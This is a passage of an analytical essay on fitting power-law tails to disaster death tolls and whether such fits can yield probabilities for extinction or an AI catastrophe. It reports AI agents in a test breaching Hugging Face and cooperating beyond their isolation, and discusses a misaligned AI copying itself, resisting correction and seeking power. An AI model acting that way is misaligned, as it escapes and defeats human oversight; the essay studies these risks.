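so a disaster with S equal to T kills half the population, and each further increase in strength kills a share of those who are left. This assumes large differences in distance, wealth, health or stored supplies.

The hard cutoff gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a war that kills everyone, while the soft cutoff gives less than 1 in 3 million. Hanson assumes that humanity needs about 100 survivors living near one another to recover, and the soft cutoff gives a 1 in 500,000 chance of fewer than 100 survivors. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the two cutoffs differ by only about 4%.

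Under the soft cutoff, S has to be about 66 million times the world's population to leave fewer than 100 survivors, and nobody has observed anything that could calibrate such a long extrapolation.

The choice of cutoff also determines what Hanson recommends. If the cutoff is hard, almost no disaster leaves humanity near the borderline, so refuges would rarely matter and only prevention counts. If it is soft, halving the number of survivors needed for recovery reduces the extinction rate by about 25%, and stocked refuges look worthwhile.

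Hanson also worries about social collapse. A modern economy needs electricity, water, food and transport at the same time, and a long failure of any one of them can bring down the rest. People also have less reason to cooperate when they doubt that others will be able to reward them for it later. In his illustration, only one in 50 survivors of a disaster near the extreme end of the curve also survives the collapse. He calls the curve for direct deaths speculative. Collapse would still be a good reason to expect more deaths from the largest disasters than a record of smaller ones implies, because the rest of the country can send help after an ordinary industrial accident.

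One rough check on Hanson's tail is to compare rates for events that kill a tenth of humanity. His hard cutoff implies a war that deadly about once in 400 years. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a blog post that covers wars and other disasters, gives a rate of once in 500 years. The two figures are close, but the blog post's figure also comes from a fitted curve, with α near 1. With a hard cutoff, that curve would give extinction a probability of about 1 in 5,000 a year, a fifth of Hanson's.

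Both figures are more than 25,000 times the 8 × 10^−8 obtained from industrial accidents. The choice of which past disasters to extrapolate from therefore affects the result far more than shifting α by two standard errors, which changes the industrial result by a factor of 33.

### Biological attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether preventing human extinction from biological weapons is a good use of money, and estimated the risk in several ways. They call one of them "naive power law extrapolation". It uses an α of 0.5 for terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons, so that the share of attacks killing more than 5 billion people is

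(5 billion)^−0.5 = 1.4 × 10^−5

They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size eventually leads to extinction, which gives an annual extinction probability of 1.4 × 10^−6.

The formula has no threshold, which is equivalent to a threshold of one death, so the attack rate should count only fatal attacks. One a year is then too high, because most recorded attacks killed nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015 that caused one death in total. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 were fatal, killing five people. Adding the two rates gives about one fatal attack every 16 years, which lowers the estimate to 9 × 10^−8.

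The exponent may not describe deaths either. The paper cites the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example of attacks with more than 1,000 casualties. Nearly all of those casualties were injuries, and far fewer than 100 were deaths.

For biological warfare, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the same exponent as Hanson, 0.41, which implies that about 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths and a 10% chance that extinction follows, which gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10^−7 a year. Here the missing threshold biases the result downwards. Standard lists of wars start at 1,000 battle deaths, and starting the curve there raises the estimate to about 9 × 10^−6 a year.

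Correcting the threshold thus divides the terrorism estimate by 16 and multiplies the warfare estimate by 17. Each of the 10% factors could also be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and no one could detect the error from records of attacks.

The estimates from their other methods differ even more. An informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a median 2% chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction by 2100, or about 2 × 10^−4 a year. A model of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens gave between 1.6 × 10^−8 and 8 × 10^−7 a year. It includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic threatens humanity's existence, a figure they describe as "somewhat arbitrary".

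Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge all this and present the figures as order-of-magnitude guesses. Their main conclusion also holds even if the figures are far off, because they count 1.6 × 10^16 future life-years as lost if humanity dies out. On that basis, even their lowest estimate makes reducing extinction risk at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity. Someone who gives future generations little weight needs a much more accurate probability than this method can provide.

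### Wars that kill billions

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths in wars that killed at least 1,000 combatants. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, his curve gives such a war about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the First World War, and about a 1% chance of surpassing every international war of the past two centuries in intensity. Extending the curve to 8 billion deaths gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 per war. At a rate of one new war every two years, the cumulative probability by 2100 is a little over 1%.

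A power law that starts at 1,000 deaths gives a probability of 3 in 10,000 per war if α is about 0.51. Other published exponents for wars range from about 0.3 to 0.8, though some describe deaths relative to population. The same calculation gives 1 in 680 per war with Hanson's 0.41 and 1 in 330,000 with Newman's 0.80.

Aaron Clauset extrapolated less far, to a war with a billion battle deaths, compared with 16.6 million in the Second World War. Nautilus' *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports that his median forecast was a wait of 1,339 years, assuming the peace among great powers since 1945 doesn't reflect a lasting change. The article gives a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years and a 95% chance within 11,000.

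Those percentages presumably describe how uncertain the forecast is, so the typical wait could be 400 years or 11,000, about a third of the median forecast or eight times as long. They can't describe the wait itself, because if wars occur at random and the median wait is 1,339 years, there is a 5% chance of one within the first 100 years.

Critics of Braumoeller's extension object that the top of the tail falls faster than a power law. One critic fitted more than 100 kinds of curve to the deadliest 10% of years between 1816 and 2014, using combatant deaths as a share of world population. A power law gave an annual extinction probability of 1.2 × 10^−4, close to Braumoeller's. The generalized Pareto distribution gave exactly zero, because the fitted tail ended before it reached the whole population. The critic preferred the median estimate from the 100 best-fitting curves, which was 6 × 10^−14.

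The evidence that the tail bends within the range of the data is weak, although the critics are right that it must bend somewhere. Only 12 of the 199 years had more than a million combatant deaths, and all 12 were during the two world wars. The apparent bend therefore reflects two wars, and dividing each war into single years makes the largest values smaller. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the same generalized Pareto distribution to whole conflicts from a 2,000-year period and found a very heavy tail with no sign of an end.

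Goodness of fit doesn't determine the extinction probability either. Among the critic's curves, the 102 that explained at least 99.7% of the variance gave annual extinction probabilities from zero to almost 16%. Their median depends mostly on which kinds of curve the software happened to include.

Arguments about how wars work could help more. Very large wars may be hard to supply and coordinate, and public pressure to stop them grows with the losses. But Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy couldn't affect people in Australia, whereas modern weapons and connections could bring a war close to the upper limit. Much of their record comes from centuries when the practical limit was far lower, so it might understate the extreme end of the tail today.

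### How much a straight line proves

A straight line on log-log axes is some evidence that the same pattern continues just beyond the data. If deaths follow the same power law over four orders of magnitude, the mechanisms that make disasters grow have probably not changed much over that range, and it would be a coincidence if they changed right after the largest event on record. An analyst who assumes a sudden bend also needs a reason for it. Hanson's use of the power law as a reference case seems fair for this purpose.

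This evidence gets weaker with every tenfold step beyond the data. The war data cover 4.2 such steps, from 1,000 to 16.6 million battle deaths, and Braumoeller's extension to 8 billion adds 2.7, about two-thirds as many. The industrial data cover only 2.3 steps, from 20 deaths to Bhopal's 3,787, and the extension to 800 million adds 5.3, more than twice as many. The war extension is bold but arguable, while the industrial one is hard to defend without a theory of how accidents grow.

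There are no observations in the extrapolated region to check the fitted tail against. Within the historical record, a power law overstates the risk of the deadliest air crashes, but one fitted to modern epidemics greatly understates the probability of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza. An analyst can still test shorter extrapolations, for example by fitting the curve to accidents before 1970 and comparing it with the largest accidents since.

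*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) derives a mathematical limit of this kind for expected shortfall, the average loss in a given worst fraction of cases. If an analyst has N observations and assumes only that the tail is a power law with a finite mean, reliable estimates are generally impossible for fractions below c/N, where c is a constant. For 85 accidents, 1/N is about 1.2%. An accident with 800 million deaths belongs to the worst 8.5 × 10^−8 of cases, a fraction about 140,000 times smaller.

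Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty shouldn't reassure anyone, because the only error that matters in a very low estimate is that it's too low. The industrial example partly supports them. If α is equally likely to be 0.73, 0.93 or 1.13, the average annual probability is 9 × 10^−7, more than ten times the central estimate. Giving half of the weight to a lognormal would only halve that average.

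An average over candidate tails comes almost entirely from the heaviest one, so it depends on which tails the analyst included. It also has to allow for an upper limit on deaths. Any physical reason why a gas leak can't kill 800 million people holds for every value of the exponent α, so uncertainty about α doesn't weaken it.

### What to report with the number

A reader can judge an extrapolated probability only if the analyst also gives:

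- the source of the record, the rule for including events, the threshold, the number of events above it and the size of the largest
- α with its standard error, and whether it belongs to the survival function or the density
- the frequency, and the period or exposure behind it
- the number of tenfold steps in the data and beyond the data
- the result under at least one other curve that fits about as well
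- the upper limit, how the analyst imposed it, and the physical reasoning behind it
- every factor that is a guess, such as a 10% chance that extinction follows, stated separately from the fitted part

Estimates of expected deaths need even more caution than estimates of probability. Chen and Wang note that expected shortfall can be infinite when the mean is infinite, which makes it hard to interpret as a capital reserve. In the industrial example, even with a barrier at 8 billion deaths, accidents that kill 800 million or more would contribute about 215 expected deaths a year. No such accident has ever happened, and all 85 recorded accidents together caused about 133 deaths a year.

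If the power law for industrial accidents with at least 20 deaths continued unchanged for more than five orders of magnitude beyond Bhopal's death toll, an accident with 800 million deaths would have an annual probability of about 8 × 10^−8. Sampling error in α alone gives a range from 2 × 10^−9 to 3 × 10^−6. Lognormal curves that match the median and mean give 3 × 10^−11 or much less. No known industrial accident at a single site could reach that size, so the realistic probability for such accidents is effectively zero. The record provides no evidence about a common cause that strikes many sites at once.

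## Loss distributions fitted to AI incidents or borrowed for them

Trujillo could fit a tail to 85 industrial accidents because each had a death toll. No comparable list exists for AI. To estimate a tail for AI harm, researchers have fitted one to a few recorded deaths, borrowed one from data on other machines, derived one from a theoretical model, or proposed that insurers price hypothetical disasters.

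### What AI incident records contain

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. By July 2026 its incident numbers had reached at least 1,617. Reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME, and the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024.

Most of these incidents have no death toll. Between May and July, the AI Incident Database (2026) added 18 incidents involving robots, vehicles or other physical systems, 11 in which chatbots were linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice, and 8 about decisions by public authorities. Others concern fabricated citations in legal filings. About half of the incidents classified by the MIT Risk Repository involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

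The database has no fixed threshold for inclusion, and its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, because there is no agreed line between AI and other software. These decisions can greatly change a fitted tail. Suppose that in a record of nine fatal incidents, five killed one person, two killed two, one killed three and one killed five. A power law for whole numbers, fitted to these death counts, has an α of about 1.15. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 189 and 157 people. If the compiler counts that software as AI and adds both crashes, α falls to about 0.56, and the fitted probability of an incident with 8 billion deaths becomes about a million times higher.

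The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. The scores are useful for comparing very different incidents, but they are capped, like those of the INES scale for nuclear accidents, so they can't show how far the tail extends.

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is hard to place on any of these scales. OpenAI agents broke into it in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. No deaths have been linked to it, so a tail fitted to deaths would leave it out. A cost in dollars would include the repairs, but it wouldn't reflect people's worry that agents had escaped their isolation and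 cooperated.

The breach resembles the precursors in the nuclear record, such as the flooding of Fukushima Daini. Engineers can calculate how likely a nuclear precursor was to end in core damage, but nobody has a comparable model of the steps from a breach by AI agents to mass deaths. Precursors from testing are rare in the record of AI incidents, since only 2% of the incidents classified by the MIT Risk Repository happened before deployment.

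### Eight billion deaths from a few dozen incidents

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) seems to be the first attempt to extrapolate from AI incidents. It collected historical base rates for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In one method, Freitas-Groff estimated how many people each incident had killed from reports in the AI Incident Database, fitted several distributions, and extended them to 8 billion deaths.

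He had very little data. By his count, at most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone, and a reasonable count would be below ten. He tried three measures of harm, and the results below exclude incidents or years in which the measured harm was zero.

| People counted | Lognormal, per incident | Power law, per incident | Power law, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killed directly | 0 | 4.9 × 10^−9 | 2.3 × 10^−5 |
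| Killed directly or indirectly | 0 | 3.3 × 10^−7 | 4.6 × 10^−5 |
| Killed or repressed | 1.2 × 10^−10 | 1.3 × 10^−5 | 1.0 × 10^−4 |

The lognormal gives zero for every annual estimate, and so does the normal distribution for every measure.

The highest figures in the table come from the last measure, which also counts people who were repressed, for example through surveillance, so they aren't probabilities of 8 billion deaths. For deaths alone, the power law gives a probability of at most 3.3 × 10^−7 per incident and 4.6 × 10^−5 per year.

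Freitas-Groff presents the probabilities in his table as per "critical" incident. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses this category for incidents that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted national or global interests. But he fitted the curves to the larger group of "severe" incidents to have more data. He mentions dividing by 0.1333 to convert between the two, which would raise the probabilities 7.5-fold, but it's unclear whether the published figures already include this step.

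The annual and per-incident estimates contradict each other. If incidents are independent, the annual probability should be roughly the probability per incident times the number of incidents per year. For direct deaths, the two estimates agree only if there are about 4,800 severe incidents a year, and for the other two measures, only if there are about 140 and 8. Freitas-Groff noticed that his estimate of annual risk was higher than the risk from any single company or patent, and called this a fluke of the fit.

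The annual figures come from yearly totals since 1982, most of them presumably zero. If the fitted power laws start at one death, their exponents are between 0.40 and 0.47, which give probabilities between about 2 × 10^−5 and 10^−4 at 8 billion deaths. The annual estimates therefore depend almost entirely on an exponent fitted to a handful of years. They are close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation for bioterrorism, which gives 1.1 × 10^−5 at 8 billion deaths, but only because that extrapolation uses a similar exponent (α = 0.5), so the agreement doesn't confirm the estimates.

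None of the distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test, which is a bad sign because samples this small usually pass. One likely reason is that many of the fatal incidents killed exactly one person, and no smooth curve can match that cluster. Freitas-Groff calls this method uninformative about extinction and gives it far less weight than some of his other methods. He says that all the extrapolation "merits great skepticism".

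### The fifty-year maximum

The highest estimate of the annual chance that AI kills 8 billion people is 0.0104%, which comes to about 0.52% over fifty years. Freitas-Groff's summary mistakenly gives the fifty-year figure as 0.104%, which is the chance over ten years.

The other summary figures confirm the error. His tables give the same maximum for ten and fifty years, although both averages rise fivefold. The fifty-year geometric mean, 0.139%, is higher than the stated maximum, which is impossible because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

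The averages depend mostly on how he treated the zeros. Nine of the twelve annual estimates are zero because the normal and lognormal curves fall so fast. The arithmetic mean averages those nine zeros with the three power-law results, so it would have changed if he had tried fewer normal curves. The geometric mean can't include zeros, so he replaced each one with the lowest nonzero estimate, 2.3 × 10^−5. The 0.139% is therefore an average of power-law results alone.

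Estimates per AI system also depend on what counts as one system. In Freitas-Groff's figures, 0.03% of AI companies had a critical incident, compared with 11% of major AI companies. He also considers generating all AI patents since 1982 again, which would almost certainly produce a critical incident. The probability therefore varies by a factor of almost 3,000 before any extrapolation to 8 billion deaths.

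### Counting inventions that people might have feared

In another method, which doesn't require death tolls, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions, picked out those that someone at the time could reasonably have feared would cause extinction, and noted that none had.

To turn zero extinctions into a probability, he used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. A prior is a distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the data, and this one has a mean of 50%, with most of its weight near 0 and 1. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated probability for the next one is

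0.5 / (n + 1)

The fifty-year estimates range from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on how he counted threatening inventions. There are about 81 if each counts separately, or 9 if similar ones are grouped. He got a third count, of about 7, from the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks.

| Inventions without extinction | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Uniform prior | Prior with a mean of 1% |
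| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 5% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 6% | 11% | 0.13% |

The last column uses a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, which has the same weight as Freitas-Groff's but a mean of 1% instead of 50%. This lowers every estimate by a factor of 50. Because the data contain no extinctions, they only scale down the prior mean, so each estimate is proportional to it.

Freitas-Groff recognizes this and suggests treating these estimates as something like an upper bound, because they ignore everything else we know about human survival. He also calculates a limit that doesn't depend on the prior. If each of 81 inventions had carried an extinction risk above 5.5%, the chance of seeing no extinction would be below 1%. With only 7 inventions, that threshold rises to 49%, so the record rules out very little.

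These estimates also differ from a severity tail because they give the probability of extinction directly and don't cover how often AI might kill a thousand or a million people.

### Fits since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a new tail fit to deaths or financial losses from AI incidents since then, though insurers may well have private ones. The closest work measures something other than deaths or financial losses.

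*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) scored the severity of errors by 21 openly available language models and fitted several distributions to each model's scores. A stretched exponential fit best for 13 models, a truncated power law for 4 and an ordinary exponential for 4. A stretched exponential falls more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law. Neither a plain power law nor a lognormal fit best for any model.

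This dataset is much larger than the record of AI deaths, but it can't determine the shape of the far tail. The scale has only eight levels above zero, and the paper acknowledges that this rules out claims about what happens at unlimited sizes. An error's severity score also doesn't measure the harm that follows. The same wrong answer about a drug dose could harm nobody or kill a patient, depending on who acts on it.

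Cyber insurance is a neighbouring field with more data on losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) applies the tests by Clauset and colleagues to cyber risks and compares a power law with a lognormal and a power law with a cut-off. It describes the lognormal as the fastest-falling of the three. That can be true over a limited range, but if the cut-off is exponential, the power law with the cut-off eventually falls faster. The paper's ranking would therefore be wrong for extrapolation far beyond the data.

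### A borrowed curve with an added tail

If there are no data on AI failures, an analyst can start with data on a similar machine. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls such substitutes "lookalike distributions". His example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. An AI-driven robot takes over the picking.

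Perrier models the robot's performance with a light-tailed gamma distribution whose parameters come from earlier robots without AI. He then adds a small probability ε that the AI fails in an extreme way. The size of an extreme failure follows a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter ξ, so it has a power-law tail. This is the same kind of mixture as a power law with dragon-kings, except that the ordinary events have a light tail.

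For large failures, the gamma curve contributes practically nothing, and the probability is about

ε × (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where z is the size of the failure and σ the scale of the added tail. Experts choose both ε and ξ. Suppose they set ε at 1% and want the probability of a failure 1,000 times larger than σ. It is 4 × 10^−8 if ξ is 0.5, 10^−5 if ξ is 1, and 8 × 10^−5 if ξ is 1.5. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and the result would vary by a factor of about 1,900.

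Perrier proposes updating ε and ξ as data on the AI come in. This should work for ε, since 1,000 tasks without an extreme failure would show with 95% confidence that ε is below about 0.3%. But those tasks would provide no information about ξ, which describes only the extreme failures.

His other approach starts with a Weibull distribution, which is common in reliability engineering, and refits it to the AI's own performance. A Weibull's tail always falls faster than a power law, so the fitted curve gives extreme disasters almost no probability. The analyst could switch to a heavier-tailed distribution, but a few hundred ordinary tasks are unlikely to reveal that the Weibull fits poorly.

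The method seems reasonable for its intended use, comparing a warehouse with and without AI. Earlier robots provide evidence about typical delays and breakdowns but not about the added tail, which is the only part that matters for a catastrophe.

### Heavy tails from a crossed threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the heavy tail instead of assuming it. In the model, a control parameter, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it, fluctuates at random. The system is safe and the loss is zero until the parameter passes a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a new state and causes harm.

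Let d be the distance by which the parameter exceeds the critical value. In the paper's main example, the size of the jump is proportional to √d. If the loss is proportional to the jump, a loss twice as large requires a distance four times as large, and

P(loss ≥ y) = P(d ≥ Cy²)

where C is a constant. If d follows a power law with an exponent of 1, the loss follows one with an exponent of 2. But if d has an exponential tail, the probability falls like e^(−Cy²) with a suitable constant, which is even faster than an exponential. The loss has a heavy tail only because the model assumes one for the control parameter. Crossing a threshold doesn't create it.

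The proof is also inconsistent with the formula above. It assumes that the distance needed for a loss of y shrinks towards zero as y grows, but under the formula this distance grows with y. The assumption would fit a version in which the jump is largest right at the threshold, which Perrier mentions but doesn't work through. If the loss is proportional to 1/√d, a large loss requires a very small d, and the probability of a loss above y is proportional to 1/y² for large y, given any smooth distribution of the parameter that is positive at the threshold. This would produce a power law with α = 2 from an ordinary light-tailed parameter. But a system that barely crossed the threshold would then do almost unlimited harm, while one far beyond it would do little, which is hard to picture for AI.

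Perrier uses no data and doesn't identify a real control parameter, which he describes as an open question. The model can't yet support any particular exponent. It could become useful if someone found a measurable quantity that predicts sudden failures, because monitoring that quantity could reduce the risk.

### Pricing imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the lack of loss data. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An estimate based on the record alone covers only the first group. They want to imagine as many disasters from the third group as possible and then estimate their cost.

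Their precedent is a request from the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program for insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, on a given date and with a given wind. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers know which buildings and workers they cover there.

For AI, one team would write a similarly detailed story, and insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story. In one example story, a terrorist uses AI to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers.

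The number of passengers and the toxicity of the substance put limits on such an estimate that a fitted power law lacks. The weakest part of the estimate is the probability. Every added detail makes the scenario easier to price but less likely to happen exactly as written, so underwriters must judge how likely the whole class of similar attacks is. If two scenarios describe overlapping classes, adding up their expected losses counts some disasters twice. Nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from scenarios that no one has written.

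The paper's mathematical assumptions also limit how heavy the tail can be. Like the forecasts of nuclear losses, it uses a version of the compound Poisson model. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the cost has a finite average and a moment-generating function, from which all its moments, such as the mean and the variance, can be derived. No power law without an upper limit meets the second condition, because its moments of order α and above are infinite.

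Real losses have an upper limit, so this isn't a serious objection in principle. But the underwriters would have to estimate that limit for each type of disaster, using their judgement in place of the missing data.

### Whether losses per incident are growing

Insurers already carry some of this risk, mostly under policies that don't mention AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that underwrites AI risk, but he and his coauthors are fairly open about the weakness of their data.

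Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

Trout and colleagues have only examples of severity. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

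These examples don't show that the tail has become heavier. The largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution never changes. With four times as many incidents, the largest would typically be four times as costly at α = 1 and 12 times at α = 0.55. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is much larger than that, but the examples are hand-picked, and the later ones are claims or guesses about settlements, not confirmed losses.

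The argument about shared causes is stronger. According to the paper, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could hit thousands of businesses at once. A record of separate small claims would not show this risk until such a fault occurred. The measured tail would then depend on whether compilers counted the fault as thousands of events or as one, as they would under the rule for nuclear accidents.

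Counting indirect costs could change a disaster's measured size just as much. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about 100 billion dollars in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. They model this on the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the market for terrorism insurance collapsed. The larger figure reflects the cost of the reaction to a disaster, like the cost of safety upgrades after Three Mile Island, and is based on a scenario rather than any recorded AI loss.

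## Whether past disasters can justify a probability for an AI catastrophe

AI incidents have killed too few people to show the shape of their own tail. An analyst who wants a probability for a civilization-scale AI disaster therefore has to borrow a tail from other hazards. As in the industrial example, the analyst would estimate how many accidents above a threshold to expect each year, here from the amount of exposure to AI, and multiply by the share that would reach 800 million deaths. Taking the accident rate and the exponent α from past disasters makes sense only if four premises hold:

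- AI failures belong to the same class as the disasters in the record.
- The process behind them is stable enough for old rates to apply in future.
- The tail continues to 800 million deaths.
- There is a sensible way to count exposure to AI.

### Whether AI failures belong with past disasters

The argument for using past disasters to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from research on forecasting. People can predict from the details of a case (the inside view) or from how often similar cases turned out a certain way (the outside view). Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock's work, in which the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

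The feeling that AI is incomparable is only a weak objection to an outside-view forecast, because such forecasts often feel wrong to the people making them. Earlier inventions seemed incomparable too, and none of the roughly 81 that Freitas-Groff counted as threatening has ended humanity. A base rate is also a useful check, because hardly anyone can intuitively tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. Anyone who puts the risk at 100 times the base rate has to explain which feature of AI justifies the difference.

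The outside view has a good record on questions like whether a project will finish on time, where there are many past cases and forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but nobody has a track record at predicting global catastrophes.

The main objection to putting AI in this class is that accidents end once they run out of energy or can't spread any further. The gas at Bhopal dispersed, and the reservoir at Banqiao emptied. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might instead copy itself to other computers and resist correction. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason to expect more damage from AGI than from accidental risks.

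In the cascade model of accidents, the tail gets heavier as accidents become more likely to continue from one stage to the next. An AI that learns from each attempt to stop it could push that probability towards 1, and the tail exponent α would then fall towards 0. We can't infer from a record of chemical leaks whether this would happen.

The objection applies to only some AI failures. Past machine accidents are a sensible reference class for an ordinary accident, such as a delivery robot hitting a pedestrian. But the AI failures that best fit this class are also the least able to kill 800 million people.

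Researchers hesitate to pool even civil and interstate wars, which are much more alike than past technological disasters and an AI catastrophe. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) excludes civil wars, although they are about three times as numerous, because they have different causes and tend to be smaller. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports that it is difficult to assess whether civil and interstate wars become large in similar ways. If that is uncertain, there is little reason to assume that dam failures and AI takeovers share an exponent.

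### Choosing a class to suit the answer

Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes and got probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons, gave a weighted average of 0.005% over fifty years. The share of species that die out when a much more intelligent species appears gave 6.7%, more than a thousand times as much.

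Critics call this problem "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other with its preferred class until both are arguing from intuition again. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class someone must rely on to get a high or low probability. In his results, the estimated risk from AI rises as an analyst gives more weight to what humans did to other animals.

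This is a good reason to compare classes, but it doesn't make any one number reliable. An analyst can at least choose the class before calculating and name the shared feature that makes the harm grow. Saying that both are technologies is too loose, because the exponents for different technologies range from about 0.4 to almost 3.

### Steinhardt's drivers of catastrophe

For *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, combined lists of past catastrophes and found 85 events that had each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He also considered technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller.

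Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about two per century. Steinhardt extends their distribution to larger events and estimates that one kills a tenth of humanity every 500 years, which implies a 5% chance in 25 years.

He argues that the mere presence of technology can't raise the risk far above this base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of this kind. To have a global impact, something must either start on a global scale or be able to reach one. The main causes in his data are large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims aren't adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking resources or power.

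AI shares several of these properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could probably train it to coordinate in far larger groups than the roughly 150 people humans evolved to handle. It might also seek power, or cause political unrest by putting people out of work. But Steinhardt notes that AI could also help prevent famines and limit climate change. Overall, he expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% base rate for the next 25 years.

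Epidemics and wars seem a better reference class for AI than industrial accidents, because Steinhardt picks them for features that affect how far harm can spread. But only 5 percentage points of his 15% estimate come from historical data, and the other 10 are his own judgement. AI also resembles epidemics and wars only loosely. Computer worms copy themselves and have spread around the world without killing anything like 1% of humanity, so self-replication is dangerous only when combined with some way of doing lethal harm.

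Steinhardt's study of extinct species suggests that a threat is also more likely to cause extinction if it can survive without its victims. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, partly because their own numbers collapse when prey becomes scarce. Humans avoided this by eating many different things. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as they spread across the world, about 34% of mammals went extinct, compared with an expected 4%. AI currently depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed most of humanity would probably soon stop working. We can't use a base rate from epidemics to estimate how long that dependence will last.

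His claim about technology is fair for direct causes, but technology has also made more destructive wars possible. *How bad could a war get*, a blog post on the tail of war deaths, argues that 19th-century weapons probably couldn't have threatened all of humanity, while modern ones might. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If they killed a tenth of humanity once every 500 years on average, there would be an 85% chance of seeing no such catastrophe in 80 years.

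### Whether the process is stable

Wars provide the best evidence that a severity distribution can stay the same through enormous technological change. Clauset studied 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.9 years on average, and the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with α = 0.53 (he reports the density exponent, 1.53). Population, trade and weapons changed greatly over those 180 years, yet he couldn't statistically distinguish the record from the output of an unchanging process. Perhaps a tail fitted to older technologies would also hold after the arrival of AI.

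Clauset calls this stability a "profound mystery for which we have no explanation". Relying on an unexplained pattern is risky once conditions change. His tests would also miss quite large changes. From 1940 to 2003 there were five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, or one every 12.8 years, which is half the rate before 1940. But an unchanging process would produce a period at least that calm in 62% of simulated histories. The calm would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

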